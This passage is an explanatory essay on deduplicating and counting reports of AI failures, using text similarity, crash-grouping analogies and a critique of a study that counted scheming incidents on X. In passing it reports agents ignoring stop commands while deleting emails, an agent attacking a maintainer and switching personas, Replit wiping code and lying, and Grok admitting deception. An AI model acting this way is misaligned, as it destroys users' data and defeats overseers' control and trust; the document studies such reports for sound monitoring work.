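The choice of measure also affects which software is suitable. *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (2023) used MinHash to remove near-duplicate tweets. MinHash quickly estimates Jaccard similarity from a small sample of each text's sequences. This works well for reposted tweets but would miss A and C. A database of a few thousand reports can instead index which sequences occur in which reports and count the overlaps exactly.

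Containment can produce false matches when a screenshot shows little text. If a screenshot shows only the nine-word apology, its containment is 1 in every conversation that includes those words. A program should therefore also require a minimum number of shared sequences.

Containment can also be too low. If two 120-word screenshots overlap by 60 words, they share 56 sequences and their containment is only 0.48, although a run of 60 identical words is strong evidence of a match. D, the news article, is harder to match. Its containment would be low against either A or C because it quotes two lines of the conversation among hundreds of words by the journalist. Comparing the quotations separately and reporting the longest run of matching words would help. None of these measures can match a translation, because it shares no word sequences with the original.

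### When the software misreads words

Programs that extract text can misread words, and each misread word can change up to five sequences. If a program reads "60" as "6O" in the refund sentence, only two of the seven sequences still match. Errors matter much less in longer texts. If the program misreads 2% of the words at random, the probability that a five-word sequence has no errors is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90. About 105 of A's 116 sequences would then still match C, a containment of 0.90.

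Comparing two screenshots is a little harder, since a sequence has to be read correctly in both. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. In practice errors often occur together, for instance where the picture is blurred. Clustered errors spoil fewer sequences than scattered ones, since two misread words side by side affect at most six sequences, while two far apart can affect ten.

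The 2% is only an assumption, so we need to know how well current models read chat screenshots. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, relied on this ability to search X for AI systems that covertly pursued goals their users had not given them. They told a multimodal model to extract the full text of any chat log in a post's images and rate the strength of the evidence. On 52 test posts, the ratings by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the human consensus at 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the two human reviewers agreed with each other at 0.70.

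This suggests that the model read most of the posts well enough to rate them, but it doesn't measure reading accuracy, because a model can rate a post correctly after misreading several words. A database's editor could measure the error rate by typing out perhaps 50 of its screenshots, including some with blurred pictures and dark backgrounds, and comparing them with the model's version. The editor should also look for words that the model has guessed, because a language model may complete a sentence that the crop cut off, and such an addition is harder to notice than a misread character such as "6O".

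An editor can also ask a multimodal model to compare two screenshots directly. This is probably the most expensive method, so it is best kept for doubtful pairs. The model should quote the passages it considers identical, so that a program can search for them in the extracted text.

Text extracted from screenshots helps find duplicates only if the program compares it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for duplicates by comparing one- or two-sentence summaries the model had written about each post. Summaries can connect posts about the same event that show different evidence, but two posts with the same screenshot might get different summaries. Comparing the words in the screenshots first would have been a more direct way to find copies.

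### Removing text that many conversations share

Screenshots contain interface text, such as the time, the battery level, button names, a suggestion to type a question, and a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. If the program keeps these words, screenshots of two unrelated conversations can share a dozen sequences. Lines that appear in many screenshots of one product, usually near the top or bottom, are probably interface text, and the program can remove them automatically. A side menu causes more trouble, because the program may read straight across the screen and insert menu words into the middle of an answer. To avoid this, it should read each message separately.

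The program should also compare the user's words and the chatbot's words separately. The layout usually shows who wrote each message, and a transcript or shared page may label the speakers. Separate comparison matters mainly because thousands of people may paste in the same riddle or long set of instructions after seeing it online, so a 300-word match in the user's messages may only show that two people copied the same prompt. If the user's messages match but the chatbot's differ, there were probably two conversations.

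Standard refusals and disclaimers cause a similar problem in the chatbot's replies. We could count how many unrelated conversations contain each sequence and give little or no weight to common ones, much as TF-IDF does with single words. This is better than keeping a list of known phrases, because companies change them and there are many chatbots. A public collection such as ShareChat could supply the counts for well-known chatbots. For the shop's chatbot, an editor would need other conversations with the same chatbot, because it may recite the shop's delivery policy to everyone who asks.

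These counts should exclude copies of the conversation under investigation. If 200 people repost the customer's screenshot, its most distinctive sentence will appear in 200 reports, and a program that counts all of them would discard the sentence as a stock phrase.

### Two screenshots with no words in common

Suppose the customer posts two screenshots, one showing her question and the start of the answer, and the other showing the promise several messages later. The screenshots share no text, so their containment is 0, and an image detector finds only that they show the same app. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that two screenshots come from different conversations.

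The share link would connect them, since C contains the text of both. Without C, a third screenshot could connect them if it overlapped with both. Each overlap should be long and distinctive, because a stock apology that appears in two unrelated conversations could wrongly connect them.

Weaker clues are that both screenshots come from one post, that one ends mid-sentence and the other completes the sentence, or that both show the same conversation title at the top. Without any of these, an editor can still put both screenshots in one incident record because they concern the same coat, but should note that they may or may not show the same conversation.

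### How much a match proves

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a long answer is unlikely to recur exactly. As a rough illustration, suppose a second customer asked the same question, and each word had a 90% chance of matching the first answer if all the words before it matched. A ten-word answer would recur about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but a 100-word answer only about once in 38,000 attempts (0.9¹⁰⁰).

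Real answers may be much more repetitive. A company can turn down the randomness or store answers to frequent questions. The chatbot may also quote a law, a song or the company's returns policy at length. An editor can check by asking the question again several times, provided the company has not changed the chatbot since. If the new answers repeat the passage that two reports share word for word, that passage is weak evidence that the reports show the same conversation. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the conversation is genuine, because reposts of a forged screenshot also match.

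In the refund example, A and B contain no link and their files differ, so comparing links or files would not connect them with each other or with C. A perceptual hash would probably miss B because it is cropped, though a learned detector might flag it as a possible match. Comparing the text connects all three, but the evidence is stronger for some pairs than for others. If 100 of A's 120 words are the chatbot's and all 100 appear in C, A and C almost certainly show the same conversation.

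It is less certain that B is a copy. If 33 of its 45 words are the chatbot's, the same assumption gives about a 3% chance that an independent answer would match them all. This is low for a single pair, but if hundreds of customers had asked the same question, several might have received those exact words. An editor should look for other evidence, such as a credit to the customer's post, before recording B as a copy.

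F's author retyped the customer's question, so only the chatbot's words can distinguish F from A. If the chatbot made the promise in different words, the answers would have few sequences in common and the program could correctly treat F as a new conversation. But if the whole answer was "Yes, you can return it within 60 days", the text of F would be identical to a crop of A showing only the question and that sentence, and comparing words could not tell them apart.

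## Stack traces and transcripts as evidence of the same fault

Comparing words can show that two reports contain the same conversation, but the coat and boots reports came from separate conversations. To say that they share a fault, an editor needs evidence of why the chatbot made each promise. Developers also ask whether software crashes share a fault, and they usually have better evidence.

### How developers group crashes

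Developers call each entry in a stack trace a frame. Here are the frames from three invented crashes of a shopping app, with the most recent call first:

| Crash | Frames |
|---|---|
| 1 | copyText, formatPrice, showBasket, main |
| 2 | copyText, formatPrice, showReceipt, main |
| 3 | copyText, readAddress, showBasket, main |

In crash 1, main called showBasket, which called formatPrice, which called copyText, where the app stopped. Suppose formatPrice mishandles very long prices and causes crashes 1 and 2, while readAddress has an unrelated fault that causes crash 3. The copyText function works correctly and crashes only because other functions give it bad data.

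A program that requires whole traces to match will put these crashes in three groups, splitting the price fault in two. If it compares only the top frame, it will put them all in one group and mix two faults. To group them correctly, a program should skip copyText, a routine function that rarely causes crashes, and compare the next frame.

*Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* cites earlier research that supports focusing on the top of the trace. Among bugs fixed by changing a function in the trace, about 90% involved one of the top ten frames. That figure excludes bugs fixed outside the trace. A function that damages the app's memory but finishes running long before the crash, for example, doesn't appear in the trace.

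*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) measured two kinds of grouping error, splitting one bug across several groups and mixing different bugs in one group. It used over 300,000 crashing inputs for 14 programs, each with a known bug behind it. One tool tested was Crashwalk, which groups crashes only if their traces produce the same hash. Crashwalk split one program's single bug into 121 groups and another program's eight bugs into 825. Some of those 825 groups still mixed different bugs.

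Their own program turns the traces and an automatic report on the memory error into embeddings, then groups crashes whose embeddings are close. It reduced the 121 groups to one and the 825 to 22. On average, 94% of crashes landed in the main group for their bug, compared with 69% for Crashwalk, and the groups were just as pure. Small differences between traces therefore need not prevent a program from grouping crashes correctly, as long as the traces contain the relevant information.

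### Crash grouping at Microsoft

*Debugging in the (Very) Large* describes the first ten years of Windows Error Reporting, which Microsoft launched in 1999. About a billion computers ran it, and its 60 or so servers could process well over 100 million reports a day.

When a program crashes, the user's computer labels the crash using the program's name, the component that failed and the position of the failing instruction. Microsoft's servers then refine the grouping of reports with more than 500 rules. The most important rule gives each stack frame a priority from 0 to 5, with 0 for routine functions like copyText, and selects the frame most likely to be the cause.

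The system still made many mistakes. Up to 37% of the reports from a preview version of Office 2010 may have been in the wrong group because the rules split reports of the same bug across too many groups. In a separate sample of 2008 crashes in the core of Windows, up to 14% were in the wrong group because the rules combined reports of different bugs.

In a blog post, Microsoft (2020) calls the splitting error "bucket spray". It can happen when the label includes something that keeps changing, such as a timestamp. A problem that occurs tens of thousands of times a day may then produce tens of thousands of groups with one crash each, none of them large enough for the system to file a bug.

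Sometimes the traces weren't enough, and developers found the cause by comparing the affected computers. In one case, many computers were crashing in the part of Windows that records events. One company's device driver was running on 96% of them, far more than expected from its market share. Microsoft contacted the company, which found that its driver was corrupting memory.

### Adding execution information to text

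In *An Approach to Detecting Duplicate Bug Reports* (2008), Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one that built SETU, tested whether records of the software's execution could help match written reports. Their program compared the reports' words and execution records separately, and put reports that scored very highly on both at the top of its list of possible duplicates.

On Firefox reports, combining text with execution traces gave a recall@1 of 67% and a recall@10 of 93%, compared with 43% and 72% for text alone. Traces can help when users describe the same fault in different words. In one pair of duplicates, one user wrote that Firefox was "still running" after they had closed it, and the other wrote that it "doesn't always exit". Both runs should contain the same abnormal attempt to quit.

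However, the conditions were favourable:

- The reports came from the first three months of 2004, and the 1,492 that the researchers kept included only 77 duplicate pairs. The improvement in recall@10 therefore rests on about 16 pairs.
- None of the reports came with execution information. The researchers followed the steps in each report and recorded what happened, so the recordings may be more alike than two users' own would have been.
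- They left out invalid reports, including those that were not reproducible.
- They recorded every function that ran, without the order or the number of calls. This is a much longer list than a stack trace, and a typical one for Eclipse had about 30,000 entries.

Execution information beat text in short lists of suggestions but did worse in longer ones. Wang and colleagues also note that even identical runs can reveal different bugs.

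The study shows that a researcher can sometimes create the missing evidence after the report arrives. This was possible because anyone could install the right version of Firefox and run it, whereas the shop's customers can't install last month's version of its chatbot.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript resembles a stack trace in that both are text and both come from the moment of failure. But they record different things:

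| | Stack trace | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Internal path | Lists the functions active at the crash | Shows what went in and what came out |
| Same input again | Often leads to the same crash | May produce different words or no failure |
| Different inputs | Can end in the same frames | Can reveal one fault without sharing any words |
| Version | The crash reporter usually adds it | Often missing |
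| Surroundings | The crash reporter can add settings and drivers | Usually omits hidden instructions, memory and tool results |
| Selection | Software records it automatically | A person chooses what to copy |

The most important thing a transcript lacks is the internal path that a stack trace records. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* reports that developers were about five times as likely to fix a bug reported automatically as one reported by a person. The paper's explanation is that automatic reports document the software's internal state, while people document external symptoms. A transcript is much more detailed than a typical complaint, but it still records symptoms.

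One symptom can have many causes. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) traces failures that users of open-source language models reported. In 239 of them, the software ran but did not work correctly. Problems with the user's setup were the most likely causes, while 17.2% of these failures came from faults in how the software processed text. These users ran the models themselves and could inspect their settings, but the shop's customers cannot.

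Commercial products have the same problem on a larger scale. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained a month of complaints that its programming agent had got worse. The company found three separate causes:

- On 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a conversation had been idle for an hour.
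- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code.

So one complaint had three causes, and the product kept the same name throughout. The bug from 26 March also made the agent forgetful and probably used up customers' allowances too quickly, so one cause had at least two symptoms. An editor who grouped the complaints by symptom would have merged complaints with different causes and separated complaints caused by the same bug.

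Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first, even with access to its own code, and took more than a week to confirm the cause of the deletion bug. It says users helped find the faults by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples. Transcripts can therefore be valuable evidence of a cause, but mainly to someone who can connect them to internal records.

A fault can also carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why several of its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company traced the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about such creatures. Other answers mentioned raccoons or pigeons, so comparing words might not have matched them with the goblin answers. GPT-5.5 had the habit too, although it never offered that personality.

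The breakthrough was a comparison much like the one that identified the faulty driver. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. An outsider with a thousand goblin screenshots could not have made this comparison, because it also requires a count of the ordinary responses that nobody posted.

### What could stand in for a trace

An incident database could collect some of the missing information. The exact model version and the time of each conversation would show whether the model had changed between the conversation about the coat and the one about the boots. The full prompt would help even more if it included the shop's hidden instructions, the earlier messages, any stored facts and any documents the chatbot had used.

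For AI agents, the best substitute for a stack trace is a log of tool calls, which lists each action the agent took and the result it received. Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly promises a refund on a sale item. If the log shows that the chatbot opened the returns page and that the page listed all items as refundable, the page is the likely cause. If the page correctly excluded sale items, the error came later, when the model wrote its answer. The log doesn't show what happened inside the model, but it narrows the search much as a stack trace does.

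Many providers also attach an identifier to each request. An editor can't interpret it, but the provider may be able to use it to find the exchange in its records. Asking for it soon is worthwhile because providers may delete those records. Customers seldom see the identifier, since the shop's software usually sends the request, so the shop would have to supply it.

### A failure that recurs in 3 of 20 reruns

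Anyone with access to the chatbot can also repeat the question. Suppose an editor asks about the sale coat in 20 new conversations, and the chatbot promises a refund in three. The editor should decide beforehand what counts as the same failure, because the promises will probably be worded differently.

The failure recurred in 3 of 20 trials (15%), which makes the customer's screenshot more believable. With so few trials, that rate is only a rough estimate, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 5% to 36%.

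It also shows why one unsuccessful attempt to reproduce a failure is weak evidence against the report. If the true failure rate is 15%, a single attempt will give a correct answer 85% of the time. Five attempts will all give correct answers 44% of the time, and even 20 will do so about 4% of the time. A correct answer is even weaker evidence if the shop may have changed the chatbot since the customer used it.

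Several things could have caused the three failures. The chatbot might occasionally use the outdated page, or it might have the right policy and sometimes leave out the exclusion for sale items. The provider might be sending some requests to a faulty server. InfoQ (2025) reported that a routing error was one of three infrastructure bugs that affected Claude's answers in August and September 2025. According to Anthropic, each bug produced different symptoms at different rates, which left a "confusing mix of reports".

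Testing a possible cause means changing it and seeing whether the failure rate changes. Suppose 20 reruns contain three false promises, the shop corrects its page, and the next 20 contain none. The correction might still have done nothing, because three failures spread at random over 40 reruns would all fall in the first 20 about 12% of the time. If the shop ran 200 trials before the correction and 200 after, and the failures fell from 30 to none, luck would be a very poor explanation. An outsider can't do this experiment, because only the shop can change the page while keeping everything else the same.

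### Research that groups model failures by cause

Researchers have recently tried to group AI model failures by cause. *ProbeLLM* (2026) combines each question with a description of the model's error before grouping, so that the groups reflect how the model failed as well as what the question was about. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to name the reasoning weakness behind each wrong answer. These methods could help an editor find similar failures on different topics, but an explanation of a single answer, however plausible, is a hypothesis until someone tests it.

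*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests on AI agents. A language model examines the full record of a failed task and proposes what the agent did wrong, what triggered the mistake and how to correct it. The program then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change other details. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the result, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the answer in a different format.

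Huang and colleagues call an error agent behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three. They tested 119 explanations:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Recurred in some siblings, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 |
| Had fewer than three siblings | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half failed to predict a single recurrence and only about a fifth met the standard. This is a strong reason not to infer a general fault from one transcript, even a complete one.

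The 48 explanations could still be right. The agents attempted each task three times, so three siblings had nine attempts in total. An error that occurs in 15% of attempts would be absent from all nine about 23% of the time.

The study also compared Huang and colleagues' descriptions of shared failures with human judgement. Two people accepted 90.0% of the descriptions the program had assigned to failures and rejected 83.3% of similar but incorrect ones. This suggests the descriptions are accurate and specific, but doesn't prove that failures with the same description have the same technical cause.

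Similar failures also occurred in quite different systems. Four of the nine pairs of agents that differed only in the model's version or the software around the model shared at least one group of failures, as did 26 of the 181 other pairs. A shared failure is therefore weak evidence that two reports involve the same system.

### The boots and the retyped question

An outsider can use the idea of sibling tasks without access to the shop's records. The editor could ask about a sale hat, a full-price coat and a damaged coat. If the false promises occurred only for sale items, the fault would probably concern the exclusion. This would narrow the trigger, but the cause could still be the page, the shop's instructions or the model.

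Unusual details can also help identify a shared fault. Both customers heard that they had 60 days, but that may be the shop's real limit for full-price items, so it doesn't point to a particular fault. If both conversations had mentioned the same discontinued "Happy Returns Guarantee", an outdated document would be a more likely source.

On the available evidence, E supports the claim that the chatbot failed in a similar way twice, but doesn't establish that the same fault caused both failures. E could still qualify as a variant, since the guide requires only substantially similar causes.

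Atherton and McGregor point out that calling a system "implicated" does not mean anyone has proven a technical defect. They also define an AI system broadly enough to include the databases, rules and workflows around a model. An editor could reasonably say the boots case has similar causes, because the same shop's chatbot misstated the same policy and the customer relied on it.

The editor could note that the technical cause is unknown. If the shop later revealed that the chatbot's error about the coat came from an outdated page, but that its promise about the boots was a new model's fabrication, the editor could replace the variant with a related-incident link.

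F is closer to a rerun, since its author retyped the customer's question. But nobody knows how many other readers tried the same question, got a correct answer and posted nothing. F could describe the only attempt or one of 200, so it doesn't show how often the failure recurs. F would be more useful if its author had asked the question 20 times and published every answer.

The date of F also matters. If its author got the false promise the day before the boots customer did, a common cause is more likely, because the chatbot was still failing shortly before his conversation. If she got it months later, F is much weaker evidence of what the chatbot was doing the week he used it.

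## Turning similarity scores into incident records

A similarity score describes one pair of reports, but an editor needs to know how many incidents a whole set of reports describes. The scores can't settle this alone, because they can contradict each other. Suppose a columnist writes a round-up of the shop chatbot's mistakes that mentions both the coat and the boots, and a program gives these invented scores:

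- Coat post and round-up: 0.60
- Round-up and boots post: 0.55
- Coat post and boots post: 0.20

At a threshold of 0.45, the round-up matches both posts, but the posts don't match each other. One record for all three would join two posts that don't match, and any other grouping would separate a matching pair. Language models and people who judge one pair at a time can produce the same contradiction, so a database needs a rule for forming groups as well as a good score.

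### From pairs to groups

The 895 posts in the study described below form 400,065 pairs (895 × 894 / 2). A computer can compare that many pairs of short texts in seconds, but a person would need over 3,300 hours at 30 seconds per pair. Candidate retrieval, the first stage in systems like *PROBE*, would leave at most 8,950 pairs to check if it kept the ten closest matches for each post.

With this many pairs, even a small error rate can put unrelated posts in the same group. Suppose 6,000 of the pairs are true matches and a program wrongly matches just 1% of the others. That makes over 3,900 false matches, or nearly nine per post. If they are scattered at random and the program always groups matched posts together, almost all 895 posts will end up in one group. This happens through transitive chaining, in which A and C share a group because both match B, even though they don't match each other.

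Clustering methods differ in how much chaining they allow:

| Method | Joins two groups when | Result for the three reports |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | Their most similar pair reaches the threshold | One group |
| Average linkage | The average score across all pairs reaches the threshold | Coat post with round-up, boots post alone |
| Complete linkage | Even their least similar pair reaches the threshold | Coat post with round-up, boots post alone |

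Average linkage starts by joining the coat post and the round-up. The boots post then has an average score of (0.20 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.375 with those two, so it stays in its own group. That gives the right number of incidents, although the round-up also describes the boots. An editor could attach the round-up to both records, but these methods put each report in only one group.

The program also has to decide when a report describes a new incident. It usually starts a new record if the best score falls below a threshold. Suppose 100 reports arrive, 80 about known incidents and 20 about new ones. The program might attach 70 of the 80 correctly, attach two to the wrong incident and start needless new records for the other eight. It might also attach four of the 20 reports about new incidents to old ones. That makes six false merges and eight missed merges.

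A low highest similarity score means only that the program found no match. A later report may show that two records describe the same event, so the decision that a report is new should always be provisional.

### How 895 posts became 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had to make all these choices for posts with screenshots or share links. They collected 3,391,950 posts from X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested scheming or alarm, and had a picture or a link to a shared conversation. A fast, cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them as irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining 183,420, including their pictures, and scored the evidence of scheming from 0 to 9. The 895 posts that scored 5 or more went on to deduplication, which had three stages:

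1. **Similar wording.** The program compared the short summaries that Claude had written of each post, using TF-IDF on single words and two-word phrases. It grouped them by average linkage with a threshold of 0.45. This left 809 groups.
2. **Same product and action.** The program looked for mentions of 20 products and companies, such as Claude and Replit, and of nearly as many types of action, such as deleting data. It merged two groups if they shared a product and an action, all their posts fell within 60 days, and the average similarity between their posts was at least 0.15. This left 690 groups.
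3. **Review.** The researchers inspected every group of three or more posts and corrected the mistakes they found. This left 698 incidents.

A similarity of 0.15 is very low, but the second stage was meant to catch reports that described the same event in very different words, and it relied mainly on the product, the action and the dates. If one group merged with a second and the second with a third, all three ended up together. This was effectively single linkage, so it brought back the chaining that average linkage had limited in the first stage.

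### Three cases from the study

The largest group contained 112 posts, made over 17 days, about one event. An AI agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, had deleted or archived hundreds of Summer Yue's emails and ignored repeated commands to stop.

The first stage can't have grouped all 112 posts about this event, because it reduced the total number of groups by only 86. Even if all 86 mergers had involved this event, its posts would still have been in 26 groups, so without the second stage it would have counted as at least 26 incidents. The second stage joined these groups, probably because OpenClaw and email deletion were both on its lists. This event accounts for 111 of the 197 posts that deduplication removed.

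The second case also involved an OpenClaw agent, which proposed a change to the code of matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Six posts on X described this within three days, but the program left them in two groups. Posts in one group emphasised that the agent had resubmitted its code under a different persona, while posts in the other emphasised the blog post. None of the listed actions covers publishing an attack on someone, which may be why the second stage did not join the two groups. The reviewers merged them.

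The third case was a false merge. Six posts between 27 December and 4 March said that Claude had deleted a user's data, and the program put them in one group. But each described a different loss:

- an app's directory
- a database
- far more bookmarks than the user had wanted to remove
- user accounts
- recorded call data
- a Downloads folder

The first and last posts were 67 days apart, too far for a direct merge, but each was within 60 days of posts in between. The reviewers separated all six. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute the error to chaining, because the 60-day limit applied to each merge and not to the finished group.

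Limiting the time span of the whole group would have helped very little, however, because five of the six posts fell within 51 days and could still have stayed together. The larger problem is that "Claude" and "deleted data" describe a kind of failure that many users can experience within two months. The rule worked for the email deletion because one famous event dominated its category at the time. When a failure is common, the same rule groups reports because they are similar, although the aim is to count events.

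### Where the count could be wrong

Because the program compared summaries rather than the words in the screenshots, it may leave two copies of one conversation separate, making the count too high. It may also merge two different deletions because their summaries are nearly identical, making the count too low. The study gives no way to tell which error is more common.

The reviewers' treatment of Replit, a company whose AI agent writes and runs software, probably made the count too high. They found five posts in one group and separated them into five incidents. But their own descriptions suggest fewer events:

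| Date of post | Description |
|---|---|
| 21 October | Deletion of a company's production database |
| 2 December | Round-up of destructive actions by Replit, Cursor and Google Antigravity |
| 21 December | Later report of the database deletion |
| 29 December | Replit wiped a codebase during a test run and lied about it |
| 22 January | Follow-up report of the codebase wipe |

These posts describe two events and a round-up, so the total of 698 includes two or three too many. The database deletion may not belong in the total either, because the news article that Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite about Replit deleting a company's database is from July 2025, nearly three months before their collection began. If the October post is about the same deletion, only the codebase wipe should remain, and the count is four too high. A program that uses the date of a post as the date of the event will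 count old events as new whenever people retell them.

The reviewers took the group's 93-day span as confirmation that chaining had joined separate events. However, they kept together another group, of 11 posts about Claude deleting a user's home directory, which holds that user's files, even though it spanned 90 days. Those posts could all describe one deletion, since people may discuss a spectacular one for months, but the same command could also have destroyed several users' files. If each post described a different deletion, counting the group as one incident would make the total ten too low.

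Some other groups that passed review have labels that seem to describe recurring behavior rather than a single event. One contains four posts over 20 days about Grok, the chatbot on X, admitting to deliberate deception. If several users got these admissions in separate conversations, the group would contain several incidents.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues did not review groups of two posts. Subtracting the larger groups listed in the study leaves at most 45 such pairs. If all 45 were false merges, there would be 743 incidents instead of 698. The researchers expect few errors in these pairs and may be right, but they could have checked by reading at most 90 more posts.

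Missed merges are harder to bound because the review did not cover posts that the program had left ungrouped, and at least 644 of the 698 incidents rest on a single post. The study describes the review as manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for it. If the model that wrote the summaries also helped check the groups, it could have repeated its own misreadings.

### What these errors do to the trend

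Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of posts that passed the initial screening grew only 1.7-fold. We can test how much the increase depends on deduplication by changing the assumptions:

| Assumption | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| The 112 email posts count separately | 65 | 430 | 6.6-fold |
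| All 45 pairs were false merges, all in the first month | 110 | 319 | 2.9-fold |
| A fifth of the last month's incidents were undetected duplicates | 65 | 255 | 3.9-fold |

The Replit error hardly affects the increase, because only one of those five records dates from the first month and none from the last. Correcting them would change the increase to 5.0-fold at most. Missed merges alone are very unlikely to explain the whole increase, since 254 of the last month's 319 incidents would have to be duplicates, with none in the first month.

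The upward trend in reported incidents therefore looks fairly secure, even if the figure of 4.9 is too precise. Deduplication cannot show why reports increased. Possible reasons mentioned in the study include more capable models, wider use of agents and changes in what people choose to post.

Comparisons with later figures need more care. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, which continues this kind of monitoring, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the figure for June. That would put June's total at about half of the 319 from February and March. Incidents could really have fallen and then risen, but a change in the rules for merging posts could produce the same pattern.

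### How the OECD's monitor splits incidents

The OECD's monitor is more likely to make the opposite mistake, because it adds articles to an event for only four days. If a customer sued the shop six weeks after the refusal, the news service that supplies the monitor would probably put articles about the lawsuit in a new cluster.

The language model that checks each new event against the ten closest existing ones could still link the two. But the OECD writes an event's summary when it first adds the event, using three of the articles available then. The model would have to match the lawsuit to a summary that mentioned only a refused refund. It would not compare the two at all if ten other refund stories had summaries more similar to the lawsuit's.

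Mengesha and colleagues think the four-day window probably has a real effect on the monitor's counts, because articles about an incident may appear months or years later. They searched the monitor for cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. This reduced the increase from nearly tenfold to threefold, and the threefold figure is based on only four cases.

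This is good evidence that the monitor's entries are a poor count of individual events, but it doesn't measure the window's effect, because Mengesha and colleagues don't say how many of the removed entries were duplicates and how many were general articles.

Some entries cover many incidents, but each counts as only one in the monitor's total. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is an entry for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study, which covers nearly 700 cases. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an entry for the observatory's July figures.

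A four-day window misses follow-up coverage, and a 60-day window joined six users' separate losses. No window length would solve both problems, because how long people talk about an event has little to do with how often similar events occur. Comparing the dates of the events themselves would be better when the reports give them. A lawsuit in November and an article in September could then match if both described a refusal on 3 September.

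### Which error costs more

Allmendinger and colleagues told their program to keep doubtful cases separate, since a wrong merge makes an incident disappear. The Claude deletions support that rule. Merged into a single record, they would look like one user's bad luck, even though six users lost data in less than ten weeks, and each user's account of what led to the deletion would be harder to find.

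But missed merges can do serious harm in a system that looks for sudden increases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues hope that monitoring like theirs will help governments respond to emergencies. If the email deletion had been counted as 26 or more incidents in just over two weeks, it might have looked like the start of an outbreak. Officials who investigated and found that the reports all concerned one inbox would have reason to take the next warning less seriously.

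If a database can put a rough cost on each error, it can calculate when to merge. Let p be the probability that two reports describe the same event, F the cost of a false merge and M the cost of a missed merge. Merging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and keeping the reports separate has an expected cost of p × M. Merging is therefore cheaper when:

p > F / (F + M)

Let p be the probability that two reports describe the same incident. If a false merge and a missed duplicate are equally harmful, the program should merge the reports when p is above 0.5. If a false merge is nine times as harmful, it should merge them only when p is above 0.9. A public archive could use the higher threshold and an alarm system the lower one, even with the same reports.

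A cosine similarity of 0.9 doesn't mean that two reports have a 90% chance of describing the same event. Converting scores into probabilities requires pairs of reports that people have already judged. If 60 of 100 pairs with scores between 0.85 and 0.95 are true matches, then a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6.

### Measuring both errors on a labelled sample

Shaffer Shane and colleagues revised their method several times after spot checks, but published no error rate for it. To obtain one, a database's maintainers could ask two people to group a sample of reports by event without seeing the program's scores or each other's answers. The two would then discuss any disagreements and compare the agreed groups with the program's.

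Of five of the invented reports about the shop, A, B, C and D concern the coat, and E concerns the boots. If the program puts A, B and E in one group and C and D in another, it finds the correct number of incidents, two, but neither group is right. The total is correct only because the program wrongly merged E with A and B and also failed to merge A and B with C and D. Database maintainers who checked only the total would conclude that the program worked perfectly.

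Two measures reveal the errors:

- **Precision** is the share of the pairs the program joined that belong together. It joined four pairs (AB, AE, BE and CD), of which AB and CD are correct, so precision is 50%. False merges lower it.
- **Recall** is the share of the pairs that belong together that the program joined. The four coat reports form six pairs and the program joined two, so recall is 33%. Missed merges lower it.

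This recall is a different measure from recall@k.

One famous event can distort measures based on pairs. The 112 email posts form 6,216 pairs, while all the other groups in the study form only about 200. A program that grouped only the email posts would have a recall of about 97% despite missing every other duplicate.

B-cubed, a measure designed for clustering, reduces this problem by calculating precision and recall for each report and then averaging them across reports. Two of the three reports in A's group, including A itself, concern the coat, so A's precision is 2/3. The group contains two of the four coat reports, so A's recall is 2/4. Averaged over all five reports, precision is 73% and recall is 60%. The email posts would still have more influence than any other event, but they would count as 112 of 895 reports instead of nearly all the pairs.

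For the sample, it is better to pick 100 records and search the whole database for reports that belong with each. If an editor instead compares 100 random posts only with each other, most duplicates will go unnoticed because the matching post won't be in the sample. The search should use several methods, such as share links, text from the screenshots, names and dates, because a search that uses only the program's own scores will tend to miss the same duplicates as the program.

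Suppose an editor checked 100 of the study's single-post incidents in this way and found that five belonged with another record. The estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 11%. For 644 single-post incidents, that suggests about 32 misplaced records, with a range of 14 to 72. The incident count would be too high by somewhat less than the number of misplaced records, because two single-post records of one event add only one extra incident.

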